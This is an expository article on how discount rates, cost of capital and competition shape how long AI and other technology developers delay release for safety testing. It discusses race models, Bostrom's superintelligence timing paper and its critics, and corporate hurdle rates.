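# Discount rates, impatience and the cost of delaying for safety in technology races

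## Discounting, delay and races: the basic ideas

A technology race is a contest in which two or more developers, whether firms or states, try to be first with a new technology because the first to succeed takes most of the reward. Safety work, such as weeks of testing before a release or months of research before the next development step, delays the developer's reward and gives a rival the chance to take it. Economists have modelled races of this kind since the late 1970s, at first to study patents. Work applying these models to artificial intelligence (AI) is recent, and much of it dates from 2026.

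Waiting has drawbacks outside races too. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use the term "intertemporal choice" for any decision that weighs costs against benefits at different times. Examples include saving for a pension and holding back a finished product to test it. The discount rate is the usual tool for analysing these decisions.

### Present value and the cost of a wait

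The discount rate, written r, is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down a payoff for arriving later. Present value is what the payoff is worth today after that markdown. If a payoff of size V arrives d years later than it might have, its present value shrinks to

V × e^(−rd)

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The exponential form means that in every short stretch of waiting the payoff loses the same proportion of whatever value it still has. At 10% a year, a payoff that arrives three months late (d = 0.25) keeps e^(−0.025) of its value, which is 97.5%, so the wait takes off about 2.5%. For short waits it is enough to multiply the rate by the time, since 10% times a quarter of a year also gives 2.5%. Over long waits this shortcut goes wrong: ten years at 10% take off 63% of the value, where simple multiplication would leave nothing.

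| Discount rate | Value lost in one month | In three months | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.25% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 10% a year | 0.8% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 30% a year | 2.5% | 7.2% | 25.9% |

The higher a decision-maker's discount rate, the more impatient they are. Even at a moderate rate, delaying a large prize can mean a large loss. A firm that expects a prize of $10 billion and discounts at 10% a year loses about $250 million of present value by waiting three months. That is far more than a testing team's wages but a small fraction of the prize, so two people can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether the delay is expensive.

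The formula holds only if delay postpones the payoff without reducing it. If a product will be obsolete on a fixed date no matter when it goes on sale, delay also shortens the time it can be sold, so the discount rate alone understates the loss.

A safety delay is extra time that a developer spends on testing or risk reduction before release or before the next development step. Not all safety work causes a delay, since a firm might hire twice as many testers and finish on the same day. Discounting hardly affects that extra expense, but it matters when the work postpones the date, as when a trial takes a fixed number of weeks however many people run it.

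A horizon is the date, or the number of rounds, after which a decision-maker gives payoffs no weight. Discounting, even at a high rate, reduces a payoff's weight gradually as the delay grows, whereas a horizon cuts it to zero. For example, a manager might care about nothing beyond the end of her five-year contract. If a payoff is due one month before the contract ends, a three-month delay makes it worthless to her, but the same delay to a payoff due in year two might hardly trouble her. Many models of races have no such cut-off and treat time as endless.

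### Three things that look like impatience

People call a developer "impatient" when it will not wait. The word covers at least three reasons for hurrying, which call for different remedies.

The simplest reason for discounting is what economists call pure time preference. A person with this preference would rather have the same good thing now than later, even if it is certain to come and they could do nothing with it in the meantime.

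The cost of money is separate from impatience. A firm that has borrowed $1 billion at 8% pays about $20 million in interest for every three months that its product stays off the market, however patient its managers are. A firm that uses its own cash forgoes the return it could have earned by investing the cash elsewhere. Irving Fisher's *The Theory of Interest* (1930) distinguishes impatience to spend income from the opportunity to invest it. Fisher's example is a car maker who gave up a year of production and scrapped much of his machinery to install new plant. The opportunity for larger returns gave him a reason to wait, regardless of his temperament. In a safety delay, investment opportunities usually give the developer a reason to hurry, because its capital sits idle during testing.

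The remaining reason is fear that the prize will be gone. A patent may go to somebody else, a customer may sign with a competitor, or a government may close the market. The standard measure of such dangers is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 2% a month means a chance of about 21% over a year. The total is less than 24% because each month's 2% applies only if the event has not already happened. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that a prize is still there after d years is e^(−hd), which has the same form as the discounting formula. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a creditor, who should charge interest in line with the debtor's chance of default per unit of time. A creditor who is content to wait may therefore still demand a high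 rate because of the risk of default.

The different reasons for discounting have the same mathematical form, so an observer can seldom tell them apart from behaviour alone. Suppose a developer gives up 5% of a prize to get it three months sooner. This implies a discount rate of about 20% a year, but the developer might dislike waiting, face a high cost of capital or expect a rival. To find out which, one would have to change the developer's circumstances. A guarantee that the prize will still be there would remove the fear of losing it, and an interest-free loan of the whole prize for the length of the wait would remove the cost of capital. If the developer would still give up part of the prize to get it sooner, the remaining reason is a dislike of waiting.

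Psychologists and biologists have met the same difficulty in experiments on people and animals. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* sets out the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou's hypothesis that people discount later rewards only because they seem less certain. If he is right, a person who looks impulsive in the laboratory may have no aversion to waiting. Sozou also showed that uncertainty about the hazard can make a person's patience appear to change. Suppose a lender thinks a borrower's hazard of default is equally likely to be 10% or 100% a year. The average is 55% at the start. If the borrower has not defaulted after a year, he is more likely to have the lower hazard, and the average drops to 36%. The lender therefore applies a high rate to short loans and a lower one to the later years of long loans, even though his own attitude to waiting stays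 the same. Economists call a falling rate of roughly this shape hyperbolic discounting, and many of them interpret it as an oddity in people's preferences.

Frederick and colleagues reviewed three decades of measurements and found that implied discount rates varied enormously between studies. They insisted on separating time preference from the many other considerations that affect choices over time. This distinction matters even more in technology races, where a high implied rate is weak evidence of impatience because it may reflect the risk of losing the prize.

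### A race in outline

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives the usual economic definition of a race, in which firms invest in research and development (R&D) to be the first to make a discovery. The first receives a prize, often a patent, and the others receive nothing or a smaller prize. One of his examples is the sequencing of the human genome. After Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the Project announced that it would move its target date forward from 2005 to 2003. The Project probably did so because it had a new competitor, not because its scientists had become more impatient, although better sequencing machines may also have helped.

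Suppose two developers, A and B, each expect to finish a system in about a year. Each has an even chance of being first, and proper safety testing takes three more months. If both test, the order in which they finish doesn't change, and each loses only the value of the wait, which is 2.5% at a discount rate of 10%. If only A tests, it loses the same 2.5% and part of its chance of winning. If that chance falls from 50% to 40%, A's expected prize falls by a fifth before discounting and by 22% once the wait is included.

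These figures are invented, but they show how the two losses differ. Even with a discount rate of zero, A would face the loss of a fifth. If A skips the tests to avoid that loss, it is engaging in preemption, which means moving earlier than one would like in order to move before a rival. If A and B agreed that both would test, A would avoid the larger loss but not the smaller one, because both developers would still have to wait.

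### Races without a clock

Some of the best-known models of AI races leave out delay. The earliest of these, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and some maximum μ equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

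A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if another team's does, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity", not the constant 2.718 in the discounting formula. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with watching another team win, is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. The price is extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and since each of the n equally placed teams wins with probability 1/n, that price is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the price are equal, which happens at

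s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this figure comes to 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is one half. With five teams it is four fifths. With two teams and half the enmity it is zero. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, a result that surprised the authors.

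In this model, the score determines which team finishes first but not when, so a cautious winner collects its prize no later than a reckless one. Suppose all payoffs arrive T years from now and are multiplied by the same discount factor. The gain and the loss from cutting safety then shrink in the same proportion, so s stays at μ/(en), and very patient and very impatient teams choose the same level of safety. The discount rate would matter only if more safety delayed the payoff, but in this model more safety lowers a team's chance of winning without delaying the payoff. Armstrong and colleagues note that in a race of some length, teams may reduce their precautions gradually until they reach the equilibrium, but this describes how teams get there and doesn't change the payoffs.

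Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The reason, Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, is that a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

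Time plays a limited role here, though a larger one than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because spending resources on safety also slows the arrival of AGI. But firms compete through how they divide their resources, and a cautious firm gives up some of its chance of being first to its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, class both models as static, which means that each player chooses once and cannot later respond to what a rival does.

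Models of this type show that a race can reduce safety even when no competitor is impatient. The competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* do not mind waiting and have no lenders to pay, yet under quite ordinary assumptions their race ends in disaster half the time or more. The models cannot show how much a competitor loses by waiting a month. They suit precautions that work like a handicap, such as moving computing power from training to safety research, much better than they suit holding back a finished system for testing. That case needs a model that includes time, and there the discount rate does matter. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, a lower rate favours pacing, or holding development to the speed at which safety work advances, over racing at full speed.

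### The price of delay

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with this exchange. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that neither man regards the wait itself as the obstacle. However, such statements commit the speaker to little when nobody expects the condition to be met, and neither executive said how long the pause would be or what his investors would think of it.

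In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates that a racing laboratory would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the danger by at least 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that figure, the laboratory's disregard for the risk it imposes on others for 0.50, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. But Gan assumed the discount rate, 3% a year, and calls the calibration illustrative. The split might be very different for a firm with a higher cost of capital, an investor with a short horizon or a government that believes in a deadline.

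## How long a developer with no rival would wait

A developer with no rival still has to choose when to release. Releasing early brings the prize sooner, but testing lowers the chance of a disaster. This case isolates the effect of the discount rate because no competitor gives the developer another reason to hurry.

### The best delay

Suppose a developer has a finished system and will collect a prize P if it releases the system safely. If it released the system today, it would cause a disaster with probability p and get nothing. Testing reduces that probability at a constant proportional rate k, so after d years the chance of disaster is p × e^(−kd). The value of releasing after d years is

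e^(−rd) × (1 − p × e^(−kd)) × P

The first factor is the markdown for waiting, and the second is the chance that the release goes well.

This example assumes that p = 10% and k = 2 a year, which means that testing halves the danger about every four months. Both figures are illustrative, and k is the harder one to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, the danger halves every 2.9 months if a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, but that figure comes from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

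At a discount rate of 10% a year, each month of delay reduces the value of a release to the developer by about 0.8%. The first month of testing cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 8.5%. This raises the chance of a safe release from 90% to 91.5%, a proportional gain of 1.7%, so the month is worth waiting for. The sixth month brings a proportional gain of only 0.7%, less than the 0.8% lost by waiting. The best time to release is after about four and a half months.

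In general, waiting pays while the proportional gain in safety exceeds r. If q is the chance of disaster that remains, the gain is kq/(1 − q) a year. It shrinks as q falls, so there is a single best stopping point, at which

q = r/(r + k)

The delay needed to reach it is

d = (1/k) × ln(p(r + k)/r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the gain is below r from the first day, the developer does no testing at all. This happens once r exceeds pk/(1 − p), which is 22% in the example.

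| Discount rate | Best delay | Chance of disaster at release | Best delay if a disaster also costs the developer P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 8.5 months | 2.4% | 12.6 months |
| 10% | 4.5 months | 4.8% | 8.6 months |
| 20% | 17 days | 9.1% | 4.7 months |
| 30% | none | 10% | 2.6 months |
| 50% | none | 10% | none |

The starting danger p does not appear in the formula for q, so a developer that discounts at 10% releases when the chance of disaster has fallen to 4.8%, whether it began at 10% or at 30%. Each doubling of the starting danger adds about four months to the wait. The discount rate therefore sets how much risk the developer will tolerate. With a rate of zero, the developer would tolerate none and test forever, since another month of testing always lowers the risk a little.

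As safety work gets faster, the best delay grows and then shrinks. At r = 10%, waiting to test is not worthwhile if k is below 0.9 a year, because testing achieves too little. The best delay peaks at about 4.6 months when k is near 2.5, then falls to 2.8 months at k = 10 because the work is finished sooner.

A developer also loses little by missing the best date. With a prize of $10 billion and r = 10%, immediate release is worth $9.0 billion, release at the best date, after 4.5 months, is worth $9.18 billion, and release after a year is worth $8.93 billion. Compared with release at the best date, a rule requiring a year of testing would cost this developer about $250 million and cut the chance of disaster from 4.8% to 1.4%. If a disaster would do more than about $7.4 billion of harm to other people, the reduction in expected harm would exceed the developer's loss, although customers would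 also lose something by waiting for the product.

### When a disaster costs more than the prize

In the example so far, the developer loses only the prize in a disaster, but a disaster might also bring lawsuits or ruin the rest of the business. If this extra loss equals the prize, P, the developer loses twice as much in a disaster, and the value of releasing after d years becomes e^(−rd) × (1 − 2p × e^(−kd)) × P. The cutoff discount rate rises from 22% to 50%, and at r = 10% the best delay nearly doubles, to 8.6 months. If the extra loss were nine times the prize, immediate release would be worth nothing on average, and the developer would do some testing at any discount rate. However, a company can't lose more than it owns, so its own calculation may leave out much of the harm.

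An impatient developer discounts the disaster as well as the prize, so it gains something by putting the disaster off. If it discounted only the prize, the cutoff in this example would be 44% instead of 50%. Discounting the disaster favours caution only if the disaster would strike at release. If the harm would appear ten years later, a developer that discounts at 10% a year gives it only 37% of its full weight on the day of release, and impatience becomes a reason to take the risk.

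### Deaths as a cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks how long to wait, on behalf of everyone now alive, before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom, a philosopher who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, expects that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so on this view some people would die because of a delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

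Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everybody with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live, and would be 33% if superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60.

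He then lets safety improve with time. In the notation used above, with d now the number of years before launch, expected remaining life is

(1 − e^(−m₀d))/m₀ + e^(−m₀d) × (1 − p × e^(−kd))/m₁

m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years they could then expect to live.

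*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best waits when an immediate launch would carry a 50% risk. The best wait is 9.4 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, 3.9 years if by 50% and 1.7 years if by 90%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom's longest waits, like those in the testing example, come at middling rates of progress. His "moderate" rate of 10% a year is far slower than the example's k = 2, or 86% a year.

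### Why discounting can lengthen the wait

None of these figures includes pure time preference. When Bostrom adds it, people are sometimes willing to wait longer, whereas in the testing example it made the developer less willing to wait. The table shows the best wait, calculated with Bostrom's formulas, for a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Discount rate | Life after launch no better than now | Life after launch twice as good |
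|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

The difference comes from what people have while they wait. In the middle column, superintelligence offers only more years of ordinary life, most of them centuries away. Without discounting, life after a successful launch is worth 35 times as much as life without one. At 3% a year, the distant centuries count for almost nothing and the ratio drops to about 1.8. A failed launch would take away the next few decades, which keep much of their value even after discounting. An impatient person in this position would therefore risk a lot for little gain by launching early.

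If life after launch is also much better, waiting delays an improvement that people would enjoy from the first day, so impatience becomes a reason to hurry. A firm with an unreleased product is closer to this case, because it earns nothing from the product during testing.

However good life after launch might be, Bostrom's model does not always favour launching at once. As the prize grows without limit, the risk below which an immediate launch is best approaches

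(m₀ + r)/(m₀ + r + k)

This risk threshold is r/(r + k) from the testing example, with the death rate added to the discount rate. If r is 3% and safety improves by 10% a year, the threshold is 34%. When the risk is higher than that, even an infinite prize is worth waiting for, because the chance of getting it rises faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

A constant risk of death, like any constant hazard, can by itself lead people to discount the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a 1985 model by Blanchard in which it does. A founder's risk of death need not matter to a company, but it could matter to a founder who wants to live to see the result. If that founder added 2.5 percentage points to a 10% discount rate for this risk, the best delay in the testing example would fall from 4.5 months to 3.2.

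### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom doubts that safety work would progress at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system instead of only its forerunners and use it to help with the research. He expects this burst to fade later. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

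In Bostrom's model, with a discount rate of 3%, life after launch twice as good and some aversion to risk, the best pause is usually short. If AGI were available today with a 5% risk, the best pause would be 3.6 months. At 20% it would be 1.3 years, and at 80% it would be 6.3 years. These three figures recur throughout his table because he assumes that safety progress slows after 3.6 months, again one year later, and again five years after that. The table therefore gives good support to the general rule of pausing while safety work is fast and launching when it slows, but much less to any particular length of pause, since the lengths largely follow from his assumptions about when progress slows.

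Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely. In some scenarios he would even speed up the first stage. If AGI were five years away and carried a 20% risk, his best plan would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which would put the launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. This assumes that developers could shorten the first stage to nothing and that the burst of safety progress would arrive just as reliably after a rush. If the risk were 95% in the same scenario, his best plan would be to reach AGI without rushing and then pause for 4.5 years.

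Another reason to pause is to test how dangerous the system is, though testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on bad results. Bostrom models a decision-maker who doesn't know which of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, the risk starts at, and who runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The decision-maker launches sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

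Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early to be useful and leave people unwilling to pause again, or push the work towards less careful developers. It might also never end. A swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water acts as if discounting at around 50% a minute, and people who discount hyperbolically could likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrived. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, so the danger is greatest with a single dominant developer or an international body.

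### Objections and Bostrom's answers

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He acknowledges this and leaves the "impersonal perspective", which includes everyone who might live in the future, for later work. If a planner cares only that humanity survives and eventually gets a safe superintelligence, individual deaths are no longer a reason to hurry. The only reason left is that some other catastrophe might end humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, it takes the place of r in r/(r + k). With a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the planner would wait about 29 years, until the risk was below 1%, compared with eight months in Bostrom's undiscounted answer for existing people.

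A much weaker concern for the future also lengthens the wait. One reader reworked the model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the case just described, that sacrifice would extend the wait from eight months to nearly eleven years and reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Bostrom's short delays therefore hold only if existing people are unwilling to make even a modest sacrifice like this.

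The mathematician Olle Häggström adds, in *Full speed ahead!*, that even the people Bostrom does count have wishes that his model ignores, since it measures only how long and how well they live. Häggström suspects that most people, if asked what chance of everyone being killed they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would reject the question, and that few would answer 20% or even 1%. He thinks nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. His guess about public opinion is untested, but the point about consent doesn't depend on it. A launch would impose the risk on everybody, unlike a dangerous operation that a patient chooses for himself.

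Bostrom's simple test adds up life-years, and in a footnote he allows the launch risk to be read as the share of humanity that would die. A launch certain to kill just under 97% of people would then still pass, because the survivors' 1,400 years each would outweigh the 40 years each that everyone else would lose. Many people who might accept a gamble shared equally by all would refuse to sacrifice most of humanity for the rest.

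Häggström also accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed in memorable phrases while leaving himself able to say he was only exploring one viewpoint. He fears that policymakers will take the conclusions literally. Bostrom does state in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Replying to critics online, he said that he would not defend the viewpoint as the correct one, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He added that his earlier papers took the impersonal perspective, which is even further from how governments decide. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it doesn't justify the surgical analogy, which he presents as the right way to think about superintelligence, not just how it looks from one viewpoint.

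Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. If ordinary medicine might slow ageing within a few decades, far fewer people would die because of a delay. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify waiting longer, but notes that it has been slow so far. He does not estimate how likely a breakthrough is. He calculates that if AGI were available now with a 50% risk, and the death rate fell at once to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a discount rate of 3%. At 1.5% it would be 14.9 years. With far fewer deaths from ageing, the discount rate would be the main remaining reason not to wait longer.

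## Where the discount rates of firms and investors come from

In the testing example, a developer that discounts at 5% a year tests for eight and a half months, while one that discounts at 30% does no testing. Real firms and investors use rates across that range. Large companies typically pay about 8% a year for the money they raise, many reject projects they expect to return less than 15%, and venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, aim for returns of about 30%. These figures measure different things, and some overstate what a developer loses by waiting.

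### The cost of capital and the hurdle rate

A firm gets its money from lenders, who charge interest, and from shareholders, who expect dividends or a rising share price. Its cost of capital is the average of the returns the two groups require, weighted by how much each supplies. If a fifth of the money is debt that costs 4% a year after tax, and the rest comes from shareholders who expect 9%, the cost of capital is 8%. Shareholders expect more because lenders get paid first. The firm can look up the interest it pays, but it has to estimate what shareholders expect, and firms' estimates differ widely.

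Textbooks advise a firm to approve any project that returns more than its cost of capital, provided the project is about as risky as the rest of its business. In practice, the minimum return firms demand, called the hurdle rate, is higher. For *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995), Poterba and Summers sent questionnaires in 1990 to the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000, a list of the largest American companies. The 228 who answered reported an average hurdle rate of 12.2% a year after inflation. Since the mid-1920s, American shareholders had earned only about 7% a year after inflation, and holders of corporate bonds less than 2%. Most of the executives did not reply, and those who worried about short-sightedness may have been more likely to.

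Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the rates that managers mention to investors and analysts on conference calls, rather than using questionnaires. Their assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021. The hurdle rates averaged 15.7% before subtracting inflation, while firms put their own cost of capital at 8.4% on average.

Part of the difference arises because some firms leave costs out of their calculations. Suppose a project costs $100 million and brings in $115 million a year later, but also takes up $5 million of head-office time. Its true return is 10%, but a firm that leaves out head-office time would calculate 15%. By requiring 15% on that measure, the firm is requiring a true return of 10%. Gormsen and Huber found that many firms do something like this. In a later summary of their research, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*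 (2025), they put the average gap between hurdle rate and cost of capital at 3 percentage points.

Some managers also raise the hurdle rate because they distrust the forecasts of a project's supporters. Poterba and Summers point out that this penalises projects whose income arrives late. If supporters exaggerate every year's income by 10%, the accurate correction is to reduce every forecast by the same proportion. A higher discount rate instead reduces income in year ten much more than income in year two. A firm that corrects for optimism this way will also overestimate the cost of a delay.

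Other firms turn down profitable projects because they lack people to run them. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, surveyed chief financial officers and matched the answers to their firms' accounts. The average cost of capital was about 8% and the average hurdle rate 15%, according to *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?*, a Kellogg Insight article on the study. Firms with high hurdle rates had little debt and plenty of cash, but they seemed to be short of good managers and staff and to be keeping them free for better projects later. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, likewise link the extra return that firms demand to the value of being able to wait before investing. A firm with a high hurdle rate may therefore be quite patient, since it would rather wait for a good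 project than start a mediocre one.

Firms use hurdle rates to decide whether to start a project, but by the time a system is ready for its final tests, the developer has already spent most of the money. A delay then costs the developer the return it could have earned on the prize by winning it sooner. For a firm with plenty of cash, that return is closer to the cost of capital than to the hurdle rate. The hurdle rate is a better guide to the cost of delay if testing keeps scarce engineers from starting the next project.

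Many firms also have more than one hurdle rate. In the survey by Poterba and Summers, the highest and lowest rates within a firm differed by 11 percentage points on average. The few executives who explained the difference suggested that strategic projects, such as entering a new market or defending market share, got the low rates. An advanced AI system is surely a strategic project for its developer. A developer that used a low rate to justify spending billions of dollars years before any payoff would be inconsistent if it used a high rate to evaluate another month of testing.

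Hurdle rates respond slowly to changes in financial markets. Gormsen and Huber found that, on average, a firm's hurdle rate does not respond within two years of a change in its cost of capital. After three or four years, a change of one percentage point in the cost of capital goes with a change of only a quarter of a point in the hurdle rate. Cheap government loans to developers who agreed to longer testing would reduce their interest bills, but the rate the developers use to evaluate a delay might not change until the race was over.

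### What venture investors demand

Start-ups raise much of their money from venture capitalists, who ask for far higher returns. Paul Gompers and three co-authors surveyed nearly 900 of them for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020) and found that they required returns of about 30% a year on average.

The 30% annual return is a venture capitalist's target for an investment that succeeds, and many investments fail. At 30% a year, money grows to 3.7 times its original amount in five years. If half of a venture capitalist's investments meet that target and the other half return nothing, the average investment grows to 1.86 times the original amount, or about 13% a year. In that case, more than half of the 30% is an allowance for failure. Some of the risk of failure has passed once a start-up has a working system, so 30% probably overstates what its investors lose for each year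 that the finished product is delayed.

The table shows the cost of a delay at each of these rates. Businesses quote these rates as yearly returns, so a rate of 30% means that $100 has to become $130 after a year. This corresponds to r = 26% in the formula V × e^(−rd), so the losses are slightly smaller than those given earlier for a continuous rate of 30%.

| Required yearly return | Example | Value lost in two weeks | In three months | In one year |
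|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Cost of capital of a large company | 0.3% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| 12% | Average hurdle rate in 1990, after inflation | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 15% | Average hurdle rate in a later survey | 0.5% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| 30% | Venture capitalist's target | 1.0% | 6.3% | 23.1% |
| 50% | Unusually demanding investor | 1.5% | 9.6% | 33.3% |

None of these rates makes a wait of a few weeks prohibitive. An investor who demands 30% a year loses 1% of the prize by waiting two weeks, or $100 million on a prize of $10 billion. Testing justifies that wait if it raises the expected prize by more than 1%. In the testing example, the first two weeks raise it by 0.8%, which is slightly too little. If a disaster would also cost the developer an amount equal to the prize, the gain is 1.9%, well above the loss from waiting. But a year's wait at 30% loses nearly a quarter of the prize's value.

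### Short horizons and the date of a sale

Like the manager with the five-year contract, some investors have a limited horizon. Venture capitalists usually invest through funds that last about ten years, after which they have to sell their holdings and return the money. A fund manager in year nine may care a great deal whether a company in the fund goes public this year or next.

A start-up may face an earlier deadline, which is when its cash runs out. The time until then is called its runway. If it has $300 million and spends $25 million a month more than it earns, its runway is twelve months, and delaying a release past that point could put it out of business. The company can extend its runway by selling new shares, but it will then want to look as successful as possible when it sells them.

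Suppose a new product would bring in $83 million a month, or $1 billion a year. Investors value the company at 20 times its annualized revenue (its latest monthly revenue times twelve). Testing then delays the release by a month, from just before a sale of shares to just after it. The buyers see $1 billion less in annualized revenue and value the company at $20 billion less. An owner who sells 1% of the company in that sale receives $200 million less. The company loses only a month of the product's revenue, $83 million. An owner who keeps the shares bears a small part of that loss, and the share price recovers when the product goes on sale.

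A multiple of 20 is realistic. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, which comes to about $68 billion a year. When the company sold shares to the public that November, the share price valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or 16 times annualized revenue. The valuation was about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times annualized revenue, if one includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

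Owners who keep their shares can also lose if the company is selling new ones. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion raises $80 billion while investors undervalue it by 2%. It has to issue more shares to raise the same sum, and its existing owners lose about $1.5 billion to the buyers. The company could avoid this by postponing the sale until the product was out, if it had enough cash to wait.

### Why buyers might not see through a delay

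These losses arise because buyers look only at current revenue. If they knew the product worked and would go on sale in a month, they would reduce their valuation by about $0.08 billion, not $20 billion. Professional investors have every reason to find out, so it isn't obvious that a short delay should affect the price much.

The economist Jeremy Stein offered an explanation in 1989, in a model where managers behave short-sightedly even though investors are rational. Investors use a firm's current earnings to predict its later ones. Managers can secretly raise current earnings at the expense of the future, for example by skimping on maintenance. In a simplified version of the model, each extra dollar of current earnings raises the firm's market value by λ dollars. The manager puts weight w on today's market value and 1 − w on the firm's long-run value. Each extra dollar shown now costs c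 dollars of long-run value, and c rises as the manager uses up the cheaper tricks. The manager stops when

wλ = (1 − w)c

If λ is 20 and the manager puts only 5% of the weight on today's price, c is 1.05 at that point, so the manager will sacrifice up to $1.05 of lasting value to show one more dollar today.

Investors in Stein's model assume that every manager has inflated earnings, and they mark the reported figures down accordingly. A manager who reports honest figures suffers the same markdown and looks worse than the rest, so managers keep inflating earnings even though investors aren't fooled.

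A developer with a finished but untested system could be in a similar position. If buyers assume that developers release whatever works, they will take the lack of a release as a sign that the system does not work. The developer can say that it is still testing the system, but so might a developer whose system had failed. A report from an outside evaluator who had used the system would be more convincing. That option makes the problem easier to solve than the one in Stein's model, where investors cannot observe what managers have done.

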